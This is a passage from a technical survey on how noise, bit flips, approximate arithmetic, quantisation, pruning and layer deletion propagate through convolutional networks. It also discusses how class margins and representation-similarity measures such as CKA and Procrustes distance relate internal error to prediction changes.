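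Running a noisy layer $N$ times and averaging the results reduces its noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, and knowing which layers are sensitive helps decide where to use the extra runs. LeNet-5 without batch normalisation reached 57.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Borras and colleagues ran every layer twice. Giving more of the same total number of runs to the sensitive layers raised accuracy to 62.4%, with no retraining.

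Maksimov and colleagues injected noise into different layers of fully connected networks with sigmoid activations, either before or after the activation function. When they added noise after the function, earlier hidden layers were more fragile. Additive noise injected before the function changed that ranking, so which layer is most fragile can depend on where in the layer the noise enters.

They attribute the fragility of early layers to the weights in later layers. In a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two weighted sums between hidden layers multiplied the variance of independent noise by 13.3 and 17.0 on average. But a sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the activation after each sum divides the variance of small noise by at least 16. After both sums and their activations, the variance is at least slightly below its original level, so growth in variance cannot explain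 the result for small noise. One possibility is that earlier layers turn the noise towards directions to which later layers are more sensitive, as the first convolutions appeared to do in the experiments of Preble and colleagues.

### Single flipped bits

High-energy particles can strike a chip and flip a stored bit, a temporary fault known as a soft error. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated such faults in chips that run image classifiers in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They tested three networks on ImageNet (AlexNet, the similar CaffeNet, and NiN, which has twelve convolutional layers) and the five-layer ConvNet on CIFAR-10. They flipped one bit per run and injected 3,000 random faults into each type of storage cell in the arithmetic units.

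Instead of counting every changed number as silent data corruption, they used four definitions:

- The predicted class differs from that of the fault-free run.
- The predicted class is not among the fault-free run's top five.
- The confidence in the top class changes by more than 10%.
- The confidence in the top class changes by more than 20%.

The first definition gives the flip rate, the share of runs in which the predicted class changes. On ImageNet, the definitions gave similar rates. When a fault changed the predicted class, the new class usually came from outside the original top five. In ConvNet, which has only ten classes, the new class was usually among the original top five.

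The position of the flipped bit mattered most. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its digits. If an activation is 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the sign gives −0.5, flipping the highest fraction bit gives 0.75, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. In a 16-bit format, the last of these flips gives 32,768. Only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the prediction, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of 2 from 1 to 0 gives 0, which is close to most activations.

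Hardware faults are more likely to change a network's prediction when its number format can represent larger values. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats in AlexNet, one holding values up to about 2 million and the other up to 32. With the wider range, 7.19% of faults changed the prediction, about 240 times the rate with the narrower one. When AlexNet used 16-bit floating point, 80% of the wrong values that changed the prediction lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of the wrong values that left it unchanged, so range checks can catch many harmful faults.

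### Why late faults can be worse

In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely changed the prediction, while faults in later layers did so more often. Cheney and colleagues found the reverse for the AlexNet architecture, where damage to the early weights did the most harm.

Local response normalisation accounts for much of the difference. AlexNet and CaffeNet apply it after each of their first two layers. It divides each activation by a quantity that grows with that activation and those in neighbouring channels, so it shrinks very large values. Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer and measured the distance between the faulty and clean activations at each later layer. The distance dropped sharply after normalisation in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which don't use local response normalisation. In NiN and ConvNet, a fault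 was also roughly equally likely to change the prediction whichever convolutional layer it occurred in.

Batch normalisation, which most newer convolutional networks use, would not provide the same protection, because it scales the error and the signal alike.

The effect of a fault also depends on the normal size of the activations in that layer. AlexNet's values ranged from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. A wrong value of 100 is therefore within the normal range in the first layer but more than six times the largest normal value in the last. In NiN, where late faults were not clearly worse, values still reached the hundreds in the eleventh of its twelve layers.

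A fault in an early layer has more opportunity to spread, but more layers remain that could remove a large error. In AlexNet, 19.4% of first-layer faults changed the final layer's values, compared with 1.6% of fifth-layer faults, though most of these changes were too small to alter the prediction. ReLU, for instance, sets a large negative value to zero, and max pooling discards it if the window contains anything larger, but a large positive value passes through both. Small noise over a whole layer is harder to remove in this way because it affects thousands of values at once.

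In every network that had fully connected layers, they were more vulnerable than the convolutional layers. A fault in one reaches every output of the next layer, and few steps remain before the final scores.

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, lists as a key finding that faults in later layers of deep networks are more dangerous than faults in earlier ones. The original experiments support this only for networks with early normalisation or with fully connected layers at the end.

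### How often a fault reaches the output

The retrospective also collects estimates of the probability that one temporary fault corrupts a network's output. The faults were in simulated storage cells in the first two rows below and in the outputs of neurons in the other rows.

| Network | Task | Number format | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | ImageNet | 32-bit / 16-bit floating point | 1.62% / 0.28% |
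| AlexNet | ImageNet | 32-bit / 16-bit floating point | 0.38% / 0.32% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | 0.80% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 32-bit fixed point | 0.32% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | 0.30% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | 0.25% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | 0.70% |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | 0.35% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | 0.15% |
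| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 32-bit fixed point | 1.04% |
| VGG-11 | Traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | 0.10% |
| DAVE / Comma.ai | Driving | 32-bit fixed point | 0.12% / 0.09% |

All these networks absorbed more than 98% of the faults. The table can't be used to rank the architectures, though, because the studies used different number formats and injected faults in different ways. For example, VGG-16's rate is about seven times that of the very similar VGG-19.

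Even if each fault is unlikely to cause a failure, a chip can still be unsafe because it has many cells that can fail. Under the safety standard for road vehicles, the whole chip should have fewer than 10 failures per billion hours. Li and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Eyeriss, a chip design for running neural networks, could exceed this limit by orders of magnitude without protection. Its buffers were a major source of risk because the chip reads the same stored number many times, so one fault can affect many calculations.

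### Many flipped bits

Permanent faults can accumulate in the memory that holds a network's weights. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) flipped random bits at increasing rates in six networks, four of them convolutional. Accuracy was unaffected up to a threshold, then declined gradually, and finally collapsed. In a common 16-bit format, the highest harmless error rate ranged from $4 \times 10^{-9}$ per bit for VGG-16 to $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for a small digit-recognition network.

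Much of this 1,500-fold gap comes from the difference in network size. VGG-16 has about 135 million weights, so its threshold amounts to roughly nine flipped bits in the whole network. The small network has about 600,000 weights and a threshold of around 58 flipped bits, less than seven times as many.

Thresholds also differed by a factor of up to 2,781 between layers of one network. A layer with more weights receives more flipped bits at the same error rate, so these figures reflect both the layer's size and its sensitivity to each fault.

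In the two ImageNet networks, activations tolerated error rates up to 50 times as high as weights did. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing, which spreads the effect of a faulty weight over a whole feature map.

Accuracy can vary widely between fault patterns at the same stress level, which an average doesn't show. With one bit in a thousand wrong, the small digit network misclassified 12.2% of images on average over 100 random fault patterns, but the median was 6.8%, because a minority of patterns caused most of the errors. A device with permanent faults has one fixed pattern, so its accuracy may be far from the average curve.

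### Biased arithmetic

Some chips save energy with approximate multipliers, circuits that return slightly wrong products. Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how these errors add up. Suppose each product has an error with mean $\mu$, called the bias, and standard deviation $\sigma$. An output that sums $m$ products has a total error with mean $m\mu$ and, if the errors are uncorrelated, variance $m\sigma^2$. Its expected squared error is therefore

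$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = m\sigma^2 + m^2\mu^2$$

The random part of the squared error grows with $m$ and the biased part with $m^2$, because random errors partly cancel while biases add up. The bias dominates when $|\mu|$ is greater than $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. A 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels sums 576 products, so a bias only a tenth as large as $\sigma$ contributes almost six times as much squared error as the random part. The shared noise that Kolesnikov and Semenova studied also does not cancel, but unlike a bias, it averages out over many runs.

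Alahakoon and colleagues injected errors of this kind into ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As they raised the bias and random error, top-5 accuracy fell from above 80% to below 10%. The squared error predicted by the formula, summed over all layers, tracked this decline well, with a rank correlation of −0.86.

They conclude that bias is the main cause of damage in realistic networks, but their hardware test does not show this. They ran a network on a programmable chip with an approximate multiplier whose correction term they could adjust. Three of the twelve settings show the pattern:

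| Correction | Bias $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $-1.85 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0262 | 72.4% |
| Least bias | $-0.02 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0184 | 75.8% |
| Standard design | $1.20 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0161 | 77.5% |

The standard design had far more bias than the middle setting but gave higher accuracy, because its random error was smaller. For a sum of 576 products, the bias accounts for only about 0.03% of the expected squared error even in the first row. Biased errors do more damage than zero-mean errors of the same size, but when a multiplier has a small bias and a large random error, the random error can still be what limits accuracy.

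### Deleting whole layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested more drastic damage by removing single layers from trained networks without retraining them. In a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, removing one block usually made no noticeable difference, though removing a block that shrinks the feature maps did modest damage. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet gave similar results.

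Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. A signal can pass through each residual block or take the shortcut around it, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of them. A plain network has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

Deletion removes long paths more often than short ones. If $d$ of the $n$ blocks are missing, the share of paths through exactly $x$ blocks that survives is

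$$\binom{n-d}{x}\bigg/\binom{n}{x}$$

With 10 of 54 blocks missing, 34% of the paths through five blocks survive, but only 0.04% of those through 27 blocks. Veit and colleagues found that short paths, through 5 to 17 blocks, carry almost all the gradient during training. A network trained only on paths of about this length had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

The size of the perturbation may also help explain why residual networks tolerate deletions better than VGG does. Deleting a residual block removes only what that block would have added to the running signal. If 54 blocks added independent outputs of equal size, deleting one would change the final sum by about 14%, and deleting ten would change it by about 43%. Deleting a VGG layer gives the next layer completely different features from those it was trained to use.

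The residual network's error rate rose gradually but substantially as blocks were deleted. With ten blocks missing, it was about 20%, more than three times its original value, and with twenty missing, performance dropped severely. The error rate also rose smoothly as blocks were swapped into a more scrambled order. Training with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks, made the network only slightly more tolerant of deletion.

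Bit flips reversed the ranking of the two architectures. Reagen and colleagues found that accuracy fell most gradually when they flipped bits in the layers of VGG-16 and most abruptly when they did so in ResNet-50. Deleting a block removes a limited contribution, whereas flipping a bit can add a large error that the shortcuts then carry forward. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the two networks also differ in depth and number of weights.

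## Why accuracy can hold while internal error grows

Most of the first-layer faults that reached AlexNet's last layer left its prediction unchanged. Accuracy depends only on whether the right class has the highest score, so an error that doesn't change the top class doesn't affect it. Accuracy also stays the same if one image goes from right to wrong while another goes from wrong to right.

### How the margin absorbs error

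A network that gives cat, dog and fox scores of 4, 2 and 1 has a margin of 2 between its top two classes. If an error lowers the cat score by 0.9 and raises the dog score by 0.9, cat still leads by 3.1 to 2.9. If both changes are 1.1 instead, dog wins. In general, if no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the predicted class cannot change as long as the margin is above $2\varepsilon$. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) states this condition for networks with rounded weights.

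Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a related result for the overall size of the error. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the scores, the predicted class can change only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

In the worst case, the error lowers the leading score by $a$ and raises one rival score by the same amount. This narrows the gap between them by $2a$, although the vector of score changes has a Euclidean norm of only $\sqrt{2}\,a$.

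A larger error may still be harmless, for instance if it widens the gap. Suppose the margin is 4 and random error changes the gap by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The runner-up overtakes the leader if the gap shrinks by more than 4, which happens with probability $\Phi(-4/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Standard deviation of the error in the gap | Chance of a flip | Expected flips in 10,000 such images |
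|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 228 |
| 4 | 16% | 1,587 |

The error doubles from each row to the next. The first doubling would probably go unnoticed in a test on 10,000 images, while the second multiplies the chance of a flip by about 700. Accuracy would therefore appear stable and then drop suddenly, even though the error grew steadily. The tail of a Gaussian distribution is extremely thin far from its centre, so this pattern can occur without anything inside the network breaking at a threshold.

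Real images have different margins, which smooths the curve. If a third of the images have a margin of 1, a third have 4 and a third have 8, the average flip rate is 5%, 11% and 19% at standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4. Accuracy is therefore more likely to degrade gracefully when margins vary widely, and to drop suddenly when they are similar.

Margins are not directly comparable between networks. *Caliber* (2026) notes that a ResNet-50 may have margins ten times as large as those of a small MobileNetV2 on the same images, and so divides the noise variance by the square of each network's median margin. Even within one network, an image with a large margin is not necessarily robust. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, show that the smallest perturbation that changes the label is roughly the margin divided by the length of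 its gradient. An image with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8 can change label after a perturbation of 0.5, while one with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1 needs a perturbation of 1. Tarawneh found that, across architectures, margins do not explain where accuracy collapses.

For a given network design, training for larger margins can help preserve accuracy when weights are corrupted. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, trained quantised networks with a loss function that requires a larger margin for the correct class, then flipped random bits in the weights. With 1% of the bits flipped, a small convolutional network with 4-bit weights that classified pictures of clothing was 15.3 percentage points more accurate than the same network after ordinary training. This was one of their best results, and setting the required margin too high often reduced the accuracy of undamaged networks.

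*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much weight errors can change the margin. If each weight in the last layer changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the gap between two classes changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of the activations entering that layer. With 512 activations of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 5.1, enough to overcome a margin of 4. But if each weight changes by 0.01 up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel and the gap typically changes by only about 0.16. For errors in earlier layers, the bound also includes a product of the later layers' norms, so it can be as pessimistic as the worst-case bound for input errors.

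### Changes that do not affect the prediction

Adding the same amount $c$ to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. If an error changes scores of 4, 2 and 1 to 7, 5 and 4, the probabilities stay the same, although the relative error in the scores is 113%. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number also preserves the predicted class, but it changes the confidence. Doubling scores of 4, 2 and 1 raises the probability of the top class from 84% to 98%.

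Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* that the $2\varepsilon$ condition is stricter than necessary when all scores shift together. If every score rises by 3, then $\varepsilon$ is 3 and the condition requires a margin above 6, even though no prediction can change. They therefore measure how much the differences between scores change.

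The layer before the scores has many more directions in which error is harmless. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer turns 512 features into ten scores. The softmax output depends only on the differences between those scores, and at most nine independent directions among the features can change them. Error in the other 503 or more directions has no effect on the output. If random noise spreads evenly over the features, on average only 1.8% of its squared size lies in directions that affect the output.

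Balda and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole network. A small input perturbation changes the scores by approximately the perturbation multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the network outputs ten scores, so at least 3,062 independent directions of perturbation leave every score unchanged to first order. These directions differ from image to image, and a larger perturbation along them can still change the scores.

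Training also makes a network discard differences between images of the same class. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features just before the last layer become nearly identical for all images of a class. Photographs of two different cats can produce very different activations in early layers and almost the same features at the end. But neural collapse concerns variation among ordinary images, so it does not guarantee that the network will also discard noise or an attack.

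### Flips that cancel out

Suppose rounding a network's weights changes 300 of its 10,000 test predictions from right to wrong and 280 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but at least 580 predictions, or 5.8%, have changed. The total may be higher, because other predictions may have changed from one wrong class to another.

The flip rate counts all of these changes. If $H$ predictions go from right to wrong, $R$ from wrong to right and $O$ from one wrong class to another, then for $N$ images

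$$\text{accuracy change} = \frac{R-H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{flip rate} = \frac{R+H+O}{N}$$

Measuring the flip rate does not require labelled images, but *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on language models, recommends also reporting $H$, which does. It argues that $R$ often consists of borderline wrong answers that rounding happened to correct, while $H$ counts cases where the model lost an ability it had.

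Rane (2026, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*) measured flips in networks that four common software tools had converted from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. One converted ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points of accuracy on 7,854 photographs, but 4.07% of its predictions changed. Of these roughly 320 flips, 114 were from right to wrong, 102 were from wrong to right, and the remaining 104 or so must have been from one wrong class to another. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision changed any predictions, so the test procedure did not cause the flips.

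The conversion tools use sample images to determine how to round activations. When Rane converted the same ResNet-50 twice, using a different sample of 256 images each time, the two versions gave different predictions for 3.44% of the photographs. A flip rate therefore depends on the sample images as well as the conversion method.

Some networks did lose accuracy. The 8-bit versions of MobileNetV3 lost between 3 and 55 points, and those of EfficientNet-B0 lost between 9 and 84. An ordinary accuracy test would catch these failures.

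When accuracy holds, the predictions that change are concentrated among images with small margins. Kiselev rounded the weights of a small residual network to 6 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points from 70.0%, while 5.3% of predictions changed. Among the fifth of images with the smallest margins, 24.5% of predictions changed, which accounted for more than 90% of all changed predictions.

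Rane found a similar pattern in the converted ResNet-50s, measuring the margin in probabilities rather than scores. In a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped image, the flipped image had the smaller original margin 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the conversion. The margin predicted flips less reliably in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, where some conversions caused errors large enough to flip even confident predictions.

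This pattern makes it possible to check a conversion with few images. Before converting any networks, Rane chose the 200 images with the smallest margins from a separate pool. One 8-bit ResNet-50 changed its prediction for 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Every converted image network that changed at least 0.5% of its predictions on the main test set also changed at least one on the 200 small-margin images.

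A network with a low flip rate can still make many wrong predictions. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes, such as slight blur, to retinal scans. The four convolutional networks they tested kept about 92% of their predictions on average but classified only 62% to 65% of the original scans correctly.

### Losses concentrated in particular classes

Pruning, which removes weights or whole kernels from a network, can also flip predictions between right and wrong in numbers that mostly cancel out. In *CNNPruner* (2020), one stage of pruning lowered a network's accuracy on nature scenes by 0.3 points, with 168 images changing from right to wrong and 159 from wrong to right. One removed kernel responded mainly to the sea, and without it the network recognised a mountain that it had mistaken for sea. But pruning also reduced accuracy on buildings.

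If there are 1,000 equally common classes and accuracy on just one of them falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.05 percentage points. Per-class accuracy, the share of each class's images that the network gets right, exposes such losses.

In medical screening, a loss of this kind can mean missed disease. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, trained networks to label growths in mammograms as malignant or benign, then converted the networks to 8 bits. The accuracy of a Wide ResNet-50 fell from 69.5% to 68.5%, but its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 65.1 to 51.5.

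If malignant is the positive class, these averages imply that the share of all images that were correctly labelled malignant fell from about 28% to 17%, while a drop in false alarms kept accuracy almost level. The exact loss is uncertain because there were only three training runs and their F1 scores varied widely. Lowering the threshold for a malignant label might recover some of the missed cases, but it would not fix the converted network's poorer ranking of malignant growths above benign ones.

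In the best-known study of uneven damage, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each type of compression and compared them with 30 uncompressed ones. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy, and the images for which the group's most common prediction changed.

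| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images affected, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The smaller numbers are weak evidence of damage. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as affected even if compression did nothing. The image counts also include chance differences between separately trained groups of networks. Rounding to 16 bits changed only 0.13% of predictions in one of Rane's ResNet-50 conversions, yet 4% of the images counted as affected by such rounding in Hooker and colleagues' test. The evidence is much stronger for heavy pruning,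 but overall accuracy also fell by four points, so the damage was not completely hidden.

Some changed predictions are not clearly worse than the original. Human reviewers of a sample of the images judged that 20% of the affected ones had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects, so a change from "desk" to "monitor", for example, may replace one reasonable answer with another.

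Per-class accuracy is noisy when each class has few test images. With 50 images, one changed prediction can shift it by two percentage points. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer, extra training alone changed per-class accuracy about as much as removing 70% of the weights did on top of that training. Repeating the comparison across several training runs helps separate real damage from noise.

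How unevenly pruning damages different classes depends partly on the method. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) tracks the accuracy of the worst class as pruning proceeds. In a VGG-16 network, accuracy on some classes collapsed under existing pruning methods, and a rule that controlled pruning according to accuracy reduced these collapses. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports a similar result for small networks that detect computer intrusions from tabular data, where an avoidable feature of the pruning recipe caused most of the uneven damage.

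### When masked error matters

Masked error is internal error that leaves the predicted class unchanged. It is harmless to the classifier if it only shifts all class scores by the same amount or only changes features that the last layer ignores.

Two stresses that seem harmless when tested separately can cause errors together, because a stress that narrows the margin leaves less room for the next disturbance. Suppose rounding reduces an image's margin from 4 to 2, which leaves the prediction unchanged. If sensor noise then changes the margin with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a flip is 2.3%, compared with 0.003% without the rounding. The same rounding could widen another image's margin from 4 to 6, but this would not offset the added risk, because that image's risk was already close to zero.

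Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on corrupted images, especially after heavy pruning. We would expect this if pruning narrows margins, but their comparison does not show that narrower margins caused the loss.

Masked error can also harm another task that uses the same features. Zhou and colleagues rounded the weights of vision transformers to 4 bits and tested each network on classification and image search, which ranks images by how closely their features match those of a query image. These networks are not convolutional, so the results are only a comparison.

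| Network | Classifications changed | Top search results changed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.9% | 42.1% |

Classification withstands error better than search because the gap between its top two scores is larger relative to the error. Training a classifier pushes the correct class away from all the others, but it doesn't separate the most similar image from the second most similar. Across all the image and text tests, the median gap in classification was 5.7 times the $2\varepsilon$ that guarantees an unchanged top result, while in search it was only 0.08 times that amount.

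A search result can change without getting worse. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues searched for photographs by caption with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Rounding the larger of two CLIP versions to 4 bits changed 24.6% of the top results but reduced the share of correct ones by only 1.3%, because nearly as many results went from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong.

Masked error can matter even in classification if a person or program uses more than the top prediction. In classifiers whose accuracy held after rounding, the set of five highest-scoring classes stayed the same for only 28% to 47% of inputs.

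## Which measures of internal error track real damage

Doubling every activation in a layer may not change the network's prediction, while a much smaller disturbance may make it wrong. A measure of internal error therefore tracks damage only if it responds to the changes that later layers use. Researchers mainly use five measures: the relative layer error $E_l$, cosine similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance and the accuracy of a linear probe. These can give opposite results for the same pair of clean and stressed runs.

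### What the measures compute

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of activations. If $a$ is a layer's clean output for an image and $b$ its stressed output, then

$$c = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Cosine similarity ignores length, whereas the relative error depends on both. If the stressed activations are $r$ times as long as the clean ones,

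$$E_l^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

A stress that halves every activation gives a cosine of 1 and a relative error of 50%. For a positive cosine $c$, the smallest possible relative error is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which occurs when the ratio $r$ of the stressed norm to the clean norm equals $c$. A cosine of 0.9 therefore implies a relative error of at least about 44%.

CKA and Procrustes distance compare a whole set of images at once. Put the clean activations in a matrix $A$ and the stressed ones in a matrix $B$, with one row per neuron and one column per image. Subtract each neuron's average over the images and divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm. The two distances, in the form used by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, are then

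$$d_{\text{CKA}} = 1-\frac{\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^\top\rVert_F} \qquad\quad d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert B-RA\rVert_F^2 = 2-2\lVert AB^\top\rVert_*$$

CKA measures whether images that resembled each other in the clean run still do in the stressed run. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects the clean activations, using the matrix $R$, to match the stressed ones as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. The starred norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, its stretch factors along independent directions.

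Both distances ignore a rotation of the activations, a change in overall scale, and any shift that is the same for every image. This suits comparisons between separately trained networks, because neuron 5 in one has no counterpart in the other. In a stress test, however, both runs use the same network, and the next layer's weights were trained with each signal in its usual neuron, so a rotation can do great damage.

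A linear probe trained on one layer's clean activations and then frozen measures damage by how much accuracy it loses on stressed activations. Retraining the probe on stressed activations instead measures whether the class is still recoverable, even if the network's later layers can no longer recover it. Both versions need labelled images and miss changes that the probe doesn't use. Like the network's accuracy, a frozen probe's accuracy can also miss errors that only narrow its margins. The network's output layer is already a linear probe on the last hidden layer.

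### Four disturbances of one small layer

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to brightness and the second to the class, with positive values for cats and negative values for dogs.

| | Bright cat | Bright dog | Dark cat | Dark dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The next table shows how four disturbances affect these activations. The relative error is computed over all four images together, and the cosine is averaged over them. The frozen probe predicts "cat" whenever neuron 2 is positive.

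| Disturbance | Relative error | Cosine | CKA distance | Procrustes distance | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double all activations | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 10% | 0.995 | 0.00005 | 0.0099 | 50% | 50% |
| Swap the two neurons | 141% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Add 5 to neuron 2 | 50% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Doubling the activations produces a large relative error but does not affect the frozen probe. Setting neuron 2 to zero produces the smallest relative error in the table, yet it is the only disturbance that permanently destroys the class information. CKA and Procrustes distance do not detect the last two disturbances at all, though both reduce the frozen probe to chance accuracy.

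CKA also barely changes when neuron 2 is lost. Ding and colleagues explain that when two sets of activations differ only in their singular values, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between those values, whereas CKA uses products of their squares, so the largest values dominate. In the example, the class neuron's singular value is a tenth of the brightness neuron's. Its square is 1% as large, and its fourth power, on which CKA depends, is 0.01% as large.

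Unlike CKA and Procrustes distance, relative error and cosine similarity give a value for each image. This is useful in practice because an average over a set can hide a few images whose activations have changed completely.

### Comparing one layer with another

Raw distances depend on a layer's scale and number of neurons. An error of 0.1 in every neuron has a Euclidean norm of 1 in a layer of 100 neurons and 10 in a layer of 10,000. Dividing by the norm of the clean activations, as $E_l$ does, corrects for this, but it doesn't account for how much of that norm comes from activation common to all images. After ReLU, no activation is negative, so even unrelated images can have similar activations. If a layer outputs (100, 3) for one image and (100, 1) for another, an error of 2% can turn the first output into the second.

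The remedy is to divide by the typical distance between two unrelated images:

$$S_l = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_l(x')-f_l(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_l(x_1)-f_l(x_2)\rVert^2}$$

Here $x'$ is the stressed version of image $x$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two images drawn at random from the test set. If $S_l$ is 1, the stress changes the activations about as much as swapping the image for another one.

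If $m$ is the share of the clean activations' average squared size that comes from the mean activation over all images, then

$$S_l = \frac{\bar{E}_l^2}{2(1-m)}$$

where $\bar{E}_l$ is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the clean activations. With no common part, an error of 10% gives $S_l = 0.005$. If the common part makes up 99% of the squared size, the same 10% gives $S_l = 0.5$. A plot of $E_l$ against depth can therefore rise or fall simply because $m$ changes from layer to layer.

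Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, used this ratio to compare white noise with smooth deformations, which shift and stretch parts of an image slightly. They made the noise as large as the change the deformations caused. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those more sensitive to deformations made more errors on test images, but those more sensitive to noise made fewer, even when the training and test images contained some noise. The best predictor of test error was the sensitivity to deformations divided by the sensitivity to noise.

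A large internal response to noise is therefore not a sign of a poor network. However, these correlations concern ordinary test error, not the accuracy lost as noise increases. Within a single network, a rise in $S_l$ can still accompany a loss of accuracy.

Tomasini and colleagues use small convolutional networks to explain the sensitivity to noise. The networks judge how far apart two bright pixels are on an empty background. Training turned the early layers into something close to average pooling, which makes the exact position of a pixel matter less. ReLU sets the negative half of the noise to zero, so the noise no longer averages to zero and accumulates as later layers pool over larger areas. For example, the sum of 100 independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1 is typically about 10 in size. After ReLU, the sum averages about 40.

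In these networks, $S_l$ for noise grew in proportion to the width of the area a layer effectively pools over. Much of the accumulated noise is a positive shift that is similar for every image. CKA and Procrustes distance subtract each neuron's average, which would remove such a shift. Networks trained on photographs have less uniform kernels, so the growth rate may differ in them.

### Whether similar activations mean similar behaviour

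Ding and colleagues tested how well CKA and Procrustes distance predict behaviour. They collected many versions of a representation, took the most accurate one as the reference, and ranked the versions once by distance from the reference and once by difference in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

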